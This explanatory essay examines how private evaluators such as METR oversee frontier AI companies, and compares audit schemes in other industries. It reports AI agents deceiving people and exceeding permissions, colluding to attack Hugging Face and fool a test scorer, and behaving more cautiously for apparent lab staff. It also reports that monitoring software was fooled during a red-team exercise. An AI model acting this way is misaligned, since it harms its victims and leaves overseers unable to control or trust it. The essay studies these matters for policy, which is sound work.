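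Thomas also suggests a route that needs no new law. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, exempt from antitrust liability. Once CAISI had approved the standards the group wrote, the government could require its AI suppliers to follow them. This might produce a working body within months. It would also rely on two powers the administration has already used for other ends. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the same act in February, and the White House used federal contracts to spread its rules against "woke AI".

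## What can private evaluators see and stop today?

No industry-run regulator for frontier AI exists yet, and California has until 2028 to decide how it will approve private verifiers. A few private organisations already examine the leading companies, with the companies' permission. Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. METR is better funded than CAISSI, the government's own testing body. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, seven times CAISSI's annual budget, though they may spread their payments over several years.

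METR tests finished models shortly before release, examines how companies build and monitor AI internally, and investigates incidents. It has no legal power in any of this work, and what it can see varies widely.

### Testing a finished model

Testing before release can be quite shallow. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its assessment of how much Claude Mythos 5.1 could contribute to AI research. Anthropic gave METR access to the model, including its reasoning, for ten business days. METR ran a few tests, including an open-ended research task and a restricted version of a public competition in AI development. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

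METR took no payment and called the assessment preliminary. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR approved the final version, and Anthropic published it in its own document about the model. If Anthropic had misreported some benchmark scores, METR would probably not have found out in two weeks. METR could have refused to approve a misleading summary, but Anthropic could then have released the model without one.

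A launch test also misses any model that a company uses only internally. METR now considers it more promising to assess a whole company at regular intervals, whether or not a launch is near. Helen Toner suggested something similar after the June export controls.

### A month with four companies' unreleased models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. For this assessment, METR's first of this kind, each company gave it access to their most capable internal model between 16 February and 16 March 2026, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

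METR divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It tested agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks when success was easy to check, but were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgment. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent took extreme steps to gain long-term power.

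The evidence on opportunity came partly from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But a real model would have had to plan the attack in its chain of thought, which the software can read. If the software had read the researcher's notes in the same way, it would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

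METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected these limits to become substantially less certain within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But they decided which of their own secrets it could include, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the project unannounced at any point before it approved the release of its information. The four named companies stayed, but if a fifth had joined and left because the findings looked bad, the public would not have known.

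METR was open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. A reader commented beneath the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR challenged relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important enough to defend. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This may have been necessary to get all four to take part, but a customer or legislator cannot learn from the report which company had the weakest safeguards.

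### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were supposed to be taking a hacking test. OpenAI then invited two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, to investigate at its offices. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to message each other, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the software that scored their test.

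Pre-release evaluations would not have covered most of these agents, because about 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had published its evaluation of that model about two weeks earlier.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data. The visits totaled six days. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. To look for gaps, they tried to trace each of 100 random messages to a transcript. They estimated that they had seen a little over 90% of the agents'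 activity on the main message board.

But OpenAI chose what the investigators could examine. It set the dates and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned fixes. So the investigators could describe what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI had responded adequately. One OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to work together in some situations, which might explain why the agents took instructions from each other, but checking this was also out of scope. According to The Decoder, METR's July list of what a thorough investigation would need included the ability to run every model involved and to search its training data for similar behaviour. Without that kind of access, outsiders can learn in detail how the attack unfolded and still not know what caused it.

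The volume of material was another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word), so the investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One copy described an attacker's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive, and a second copy, asked to check, suggested that the first may have been too harsh. METR found no sign that the copies were lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed.

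OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, though the investigators' private report to the company had included more than a hundred, and it removed some context about how the research model was trained. METR kept the right to describe the terms of its access and to disclose whether important information was missing. It took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It acknowledged being aware while drafting that a harsh report might deter other companies from inviting investigators in.

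### Measuring the speed of Anthropic's research

METR got its deepest access at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development. A large speedup could let each generation of models help build the next one faster, leaving less time to find problems in either. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) called this "employee-like access", though Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) noted that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

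The main public measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The research group Epoch AI developed the index, and Anthropic has its own version. METR found that Anthropic's models had climbed the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

From this and other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the earlier period. It stressed that this estimate was uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

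| What METR varied | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The result comes from well-specified tasks with clear answers, so nobody knows how far it applies to messier work.

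METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

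Readers cannot check most of the case for METR's conclusion. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could state its overall conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up research could make the danger worse, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

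### What inside access revealed about Anthropic's risk report

METR also checked Anthropic's public risk report from August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company acknowledged in that report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite. Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

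This case is one of the better arguments for inside access. The public statement was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so an outsider could not have known that it gave a false sense of distance from the line.

The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold. METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current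 models. METR's work may have hastened the announcement, but the timing alone does not prove it.

Anthropic, at least, kept working with METR after an earlier critical review. In May, METR (2026) found that the same section of the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

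### Who could have stopped the work, or the company?

Only the four-company agreement is publicly known to have included a right to leave without explanation. But no law required any of these companies to give METR access, so each could presumably have ended the work early.

| METR's work in 2026 | Who decided on access | Who controlled the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version |
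| Four-company assessment | Each company, which could leave silently | METR, except for the companies' non-public information |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI, which also set the dates | METR, but OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Speed of Anthropic's research | Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic could redact non-public information |

METR could not have blocked a release or paused a training run in any of these cases, however bad its findings. It could only inform people who had that power. In September, its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents, but they did so voluntarily and can reverse those decisions.

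Private evaluators cannot delay a product or punish a company for its politics, even if their priorities are strange. This lack of power is part of their appeal to people who fear hostile officials, but it also means that evaluators with excellent judgment cannot stop a dangerous model.

Anthropic may be moving towards somewhat stronger rights for evaluators. In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators get the same access as the company's own risk teams and be free to publish their findings. Anthropic could still redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. In a voluntary accord with the White House that month, companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

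### Are the evaluators independent?

METR does not accept money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by frontier company employees. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies, some of it for its own research and engineering. This gift is valuable even though METR cannot spend it on salaries, because an evaluator that had to buy the computing would need more donations. Governments also contribute. METR lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders and has a contract to advise the European AI Office.

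Personal ties are harder to exclude. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. By that account, he was not overseeing OpenAI during the investigation, though he could already have been discussing the position. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials defended such moves by saying that the field is small and that people who have worked at a frontier company know how to test its models.

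Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. Critics have also attacked people at METR and elsewhere for their links to effective altruism. METR's donors include groups connected to that movement, such as Longview Philanthropy, and also foreign and domestic foundations with much broader interests, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts.

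These accusations imply opposite biases, since an evaluator who wants to please the companies would understate the danger, while one devoted to preventing AI catastrophe might exaggerate it. METR's published conclusions do not clearly fit either bias. It found that agents could start rogue deployments but not hide large ones, and that Anthropic's models had perhaps crossed a warning threshold but posed little catastrophic risk. This is some evidence of care, but an accelerationist could still object to METR's choice of questions. METR was founded to study catastrophic risks, and someone who thinks those risks are mostly imaginary would see even its most careful work as a product of hostile priorities. Moving oversight from government to private bodies does not remove this kind of disagreement.

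Evaluators with other backgrounds would have other conflicts of interest. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI. It is in early discussions with Hugging Face. That company knows better than most what an escaped agent can do, but it depends on good relations with AI developers. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI for its clients, and its head of AI complained to Curi that many existing tests measure only performance. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Competitors would have the expertise and a strong incentive to examine the models closely, but few companies would show them anything important.

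Outsiders can judge an evaluator's conflicts of interest more easily if it publishes its policy on them. METR has such a policy and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes similar rules at Apollo Research, which hopes the field will model itself on larger, well-established industries.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

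An evaluator also needs employees who feel safe talking to it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

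The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher could break a rule on confidential information while talking to METR in good faith, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly when the conversation embarrasses it. Outsiders cannot tell how serious any breach was without seeing the messages. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, and staff need limits on what they may share even with an evaluator that has broad access. But other employees can become more careful without knowing who was right, because an engineer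 who is unsure whether a frank answer to METR could end their career is safest giving a vague one.

METR continued to publish its formal work with OpenAI. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results on 22 October.

### Can auditors keep pace with the models?

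Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before during the eleven weeks METR studied them, so an assessment of a frontier company becomes outdated quickly. In May, METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise only in late 2026.

No one has settled what a rigorous audit involves, either. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily." He also wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, because people can't audit work they don't understand. METR's team at Anthropic, with two and a half full-time staff, fell far short of that.

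Chiodo worries that evaluators who spend more time with the company's staff, and have a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks, will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

The models can also behave differently for different people. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but with apparent employees of AI labs, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. An evaluator with employee-like access might therefore see a slightly more careful model than the public does. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Chiodo would sample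 a model's behaviour when it does not expect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random sampling does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

METR's Ajeya Cotra, another of the Hugging Face investigators, doubts that auditors are ready to verify anything. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argued that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that the field has no settled way to measure the danger. An auditor who certified a company's safety today would mostly be offering an opinion. Cotra wants evaluators to work like scientists instead, inventing ways to test important hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists without a stake in faster progress could join the debate, and readers could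 tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

The Hugging Face report came fairly close to this ideal because it gave readers much of the evidence and explained where it was weak. The Anthropic assessment, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell much further short because of its redactions. As AI becomes more important to a company's research, more of the evidence about risk will probably also be a trade secret.

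Evaluators who hold such secrets become targets. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of computing credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A company deciding how much to show an evaluator has to consider the evaluator's defences as well as its own, and the growing hacking ability of AI models makes those defences harder for a small nonprofit to maintain.

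## Do private overseers stay honest when the industry pays them?

Unlike METR, most independent verification organisations (IVOs) would earn their fees from the developers that choose them. An IVO that reported bad news could lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $3 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report carries a 40% chance of losing the contract, it costs the auditor $6 million on average. A lenient report costs nothing unless somebody exposes it, which would ruin the auditor's $30 million business. A lenient report is therefore more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. For frontier AI that chance may be small, since a danger the auditor missed could take years to cause an accident, or never cause one.

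Companies in other industries have hired their own overseers for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to hire private auditors. An auditor visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the state's pollution board. The board, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though the board could strike off an auditor for a false report and an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

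Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and picked about half at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

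- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

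Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulates (soot and dust from boilers), the auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, while the colleges found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

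The new rules cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. The improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, since some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants that could not dismiss them.

Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the study. Almost all of the cut came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the way the board punished violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to fear an accurate audit. The board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases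 where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because without repeat checks an auditor could keep the higher fee or share it with the plant, and without random assignment a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus helped, but the researchers had no randomly chosen group without a bonus for comparison. They tentatively estimate that the whole package cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

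Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that four years later the board had still not introduced independent on-site checks, and that its officials were reviewing the audit reports themselves. The permanent system therefore lacks the checks that made random assignment and fixed fees work, so the experiment's results don't show how honest auditors are under that system. Two other Indian states considered the idea but kept their old rules, under which factories certify themselves.

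A lottery would appeal to people who distrust both AI companies and officials because neither would choose who audits whom, although an official would still decide which auditors could enter it. Frontier developers are more complicated than textile plants, and an evaluator may need months to understand one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for such cases.

Repeat checks would be harder to copy in AI. A college can measure soot with a standard instrument, but no instrument measures the chance that a model escapes control. But many narrower claims are easy to check. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied on Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks. A second evaluator with access to the model could rerun a random fifth of them. If a company had inflated ten scores, the reruns would catch at least one about nine times in ten.

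### Does competition keep overseers honest?

Companies that issue bonds pay credit rating agencies to judge how likely they are to repay. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies also rated huge numbers of securities built from home loans. According to a statement at the official crisis commission's hearing, reported in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, Moody's gave its top rating to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006, and 83% of them were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of the failure. A two-year Senate inquiry also found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had ignored their own internal warnings about the mortgage market, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported.

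Duflo and colleagues cite research that provides better evidence on payment. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that competition made agencies less disciplined in rating corporate bonds, whereas supporters of licensed private regulators expect competition to discipline them. Moody's and S&P had long dominated the market when a third agency, Fitch, began to grow. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

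As Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as sound, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share. Ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults as well in the industries where Fitch grew as anywhere else, which suggests that the ratings didn't get worse because defaults there were harder to predict.

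One explanation is that a new competitor reduces the future profits an agency can expect from a good reputation, so the agency has less reason to protect it. Another is that companies shop around for a generous rating. The first explanation is more worrying for AI. Defaults are rare and come years after the rating, so investors are slow to learn which agency is careless. Disasters caused by frontier models would be even rarer. Unless the government tested the IVOs' work directly, as Clark and Hadfield suggested, licensing more of them could make their assessments worse.

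In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign raters to certain new securities, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors. The final Dodd-Frank law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never set up the system.

### Standards that nobody enforces

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution limits. Each company chose its own targets and could satisfy the code on preventing pollution by using less office paper. Each company also assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association.

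King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme's members became cleaner. They used the emissions that 3,606 chemical facilities reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for each facility's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not detectably reduce its members' emissions.

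King and Lenox suspected that membership worked as a "smoke screen". Outsiders could no longer tell a careful company from a careless one, because both had signed the same code. The association had expelled nobody for breaking the code, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The study measured toxic emissions, not accidents or workers' safety. Members may also have reported their early emissions more honestly than other companies, which would make them look dirtier by comparison than they were.

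The industry later accepted part of the criticism. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) quotes an industry representative as saying that the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes tend to have an outside threat that disciplines members, impartial compliance checks, and a way to revise the rules.

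California can at least fine frontier developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. The companies' voluntary accord with the White House, which has no announced monitoring system, is closer to the original Responsible Care program.

A strong regulator doesn't guarantee good private checks either. Aviation is a less reassuring example than an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) suggests. The piece contrasted AI companies with Boeing, which would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and Boeing chose, paid and managed the people who did this for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down because of a fault in a single sensor, and FAA officials did not fully understand how powerful that software had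 become. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone did not cause the crashes. It became dangerous when the regulator no longer knew enough to question what the company's staff told it. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and prohibited managers from interfering with those employees. A government that relied on AI companies' own safety teams because it could not afford its own engineers would face the same problem with less experience.

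### Why nuclear operators police one another

Supporters of private oversight most often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and still fund it. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant. King and Lenox report that the scholar Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But Rees's evidence is a detailed case study without a comparison group, and the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is uncertain how much INPO itself reduced the risk.

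INPO has three supports that Responsible Care lacked. One is that operators can lose money from one another's accidents. American law requires each nuclear site to carry private insurance, currently about $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute to a common pool, up to a fixed amount per reactor.

Insurers also support INPO's oversight. The industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own, considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The writer Aashish Reddy describes how a second insurer sent its own engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements.

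The third support is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. King and Lenox, borrowing a phrase from Rees, call it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO normally keeps its assessments private, but by 2000 it had twice given one to the NRC. The NRC then did its own inspections and, in one case, ordered a shutdown.

The electricity business also made cooperation easier. Many operators had regional monopolies and prices set by the state, so they lost little by teaching another company how to run a reactor safely. There was also no rival institute for an operator to hire if it disliked its grade.

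### How much of this applies to AI companies?

| Condition | Where it helped | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company cannot choose a more lenient overseer | Gujarat, nuclear power | Mostly absent, because developers choose |
| Somebody else checks the overseer's findings | Gujarat, nuclear power | Possible for test results, hard for the risk of a catastrophe |
| An outside body punishes bad results | Gujarat, nuclear power | Weak, apart from some state penalties and improvised federal action |
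| One company's accident costs the others money | Nuclear power | Partly present |
| Companies compete little | Nuclear power | Absent |

Having few frontier developers helps in some ways. Four companies can watch each other more easily than the roughly 180 members of the chemical association could, and each is prominent enough that the public would notice if it left a scheme. The easiest conditions to meet are those that governments could create by law. A statute could assign evaluators by lottery, pay them from a common levy and require a second evaluator to repeat some of the work.

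A disaster at one AI company could bring severe restrictions on all of them, which already gives them some reason to cooperate on safety. Chemical companies had the same reason to cooperate after Bhopal, but their programme still did not work. King and Lenox point out that an industry worried about its reputation can try to improve public opinion instead of reducing the harm. A developer might even gain from a rival's accident if the rival's customers switched to its model.

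A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would strengthen this shared exposure by making developers partly liable for one another's catastrophes. A company that might have to pay for a competitor's mistake would have a reason to monitor the competitor and share safety methods with it. Large American law firms compete hard for clients but have still formed joint insurance funds, so rivalry doesn't rule out such arrangements. It would still make them difficult in AI, because knowing how to train a model safely may be close to knowing how to train a better one.

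### Making the overseer pay for mistakes

In its AI Frontiers essay, the Institute for Law and AI instead proposes a law requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would assess the danger because they would have to pay for accidents.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of insured damage, an expected cost of $50 million a year. An IVO that understates this risk by half still collects its fee, but an insurer that does so undercharges by $25 million a year and may have to pay out $5 billion. The insurer also has a reason to lower the premium of a developer that becomes safer.

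Insurers have acted as private regulators before. Trout, Dattani and Kvist recall in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick. A LawAI post gives the modern example of car insurers that offer safety training or monitor how customers drive. An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that ignores its safety conditions.

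But insurance can make companies less careful because the insurer will pay for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this problem. Trout finds that some insurers have audited their clients and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to limit their liability by complying superficially and hiding information. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

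Underpricing comes from the same conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits, but the harm takes longer to appear. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that charges half the right premium has about an 82% chance of paying no claims for twenty years. By then the executives who won the business may have retired. Putting the insurer's money at risk works only if its owners or insurance regulators insist that it hold enough reserves to cover the disaster.

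Trout therefore opposes a broad requirement that developers could satisfy with any cheap policy. In Trout's view, a better requirement would cover only catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude, and would encourage the few leading developers to share a single specialised insurer. Ideally, this would be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. Trout would prohibit a developer from relying on a pure captive, an insurer it alone owns, because the company would then be judging its own safety with its own money.

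A mutual insurer would recreate part of the nuclear industry's shared financial exposure. If four equal members had to cover a $20 billion disaster, each would pay $5 billion, so each would want the other three inspected. If there were only one insurer, no member could threaten to switch to a more lenient one.

### Can anyone insure an AI catastrophe?

Some disasters would cost more than any insurer could pay. If the law required $20 billion of cover, the insurer would lose no more in a $500 billion disaster than in a $20 billion one, so it would have no financial reason to worry about the difference. After human extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim. Insurance can still help indirectly, because strong security and good monitoring make both moderate and extreme disasters less likely.

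AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests using catastrophe bonds to raise more money. Investors would put cash into a separate company, and the developer would pay them regular interest. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their cash to help cover the costs. The money would be set aside before any accident, and the interest investors demanded would give the public a rough price for the risk. A regulator could require a minimum amount of these bonds as a condition of a licence.

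A government could also promise to pay losses above a certain level. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses such a federal backstop. The backstop would make insurers more willing to enter the market and would compensate more victims, but it would weaken the incentive that compulsory insurance is supposed to create. Trout lists the expectation of a government bailout among the things that make companies careless.

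Insurers would have little evidence for setting a premium. Cyber insurers had the same problem. According to another LawAI post, they could not work out how often attacks happened or what they cost, because most companies did not have to report hacks unless personal data leaked, and kept quiet to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Insurers learned to charge for the risk but did much less to reduce it, and CSIS says they never developed a good way to verify their clients' security.

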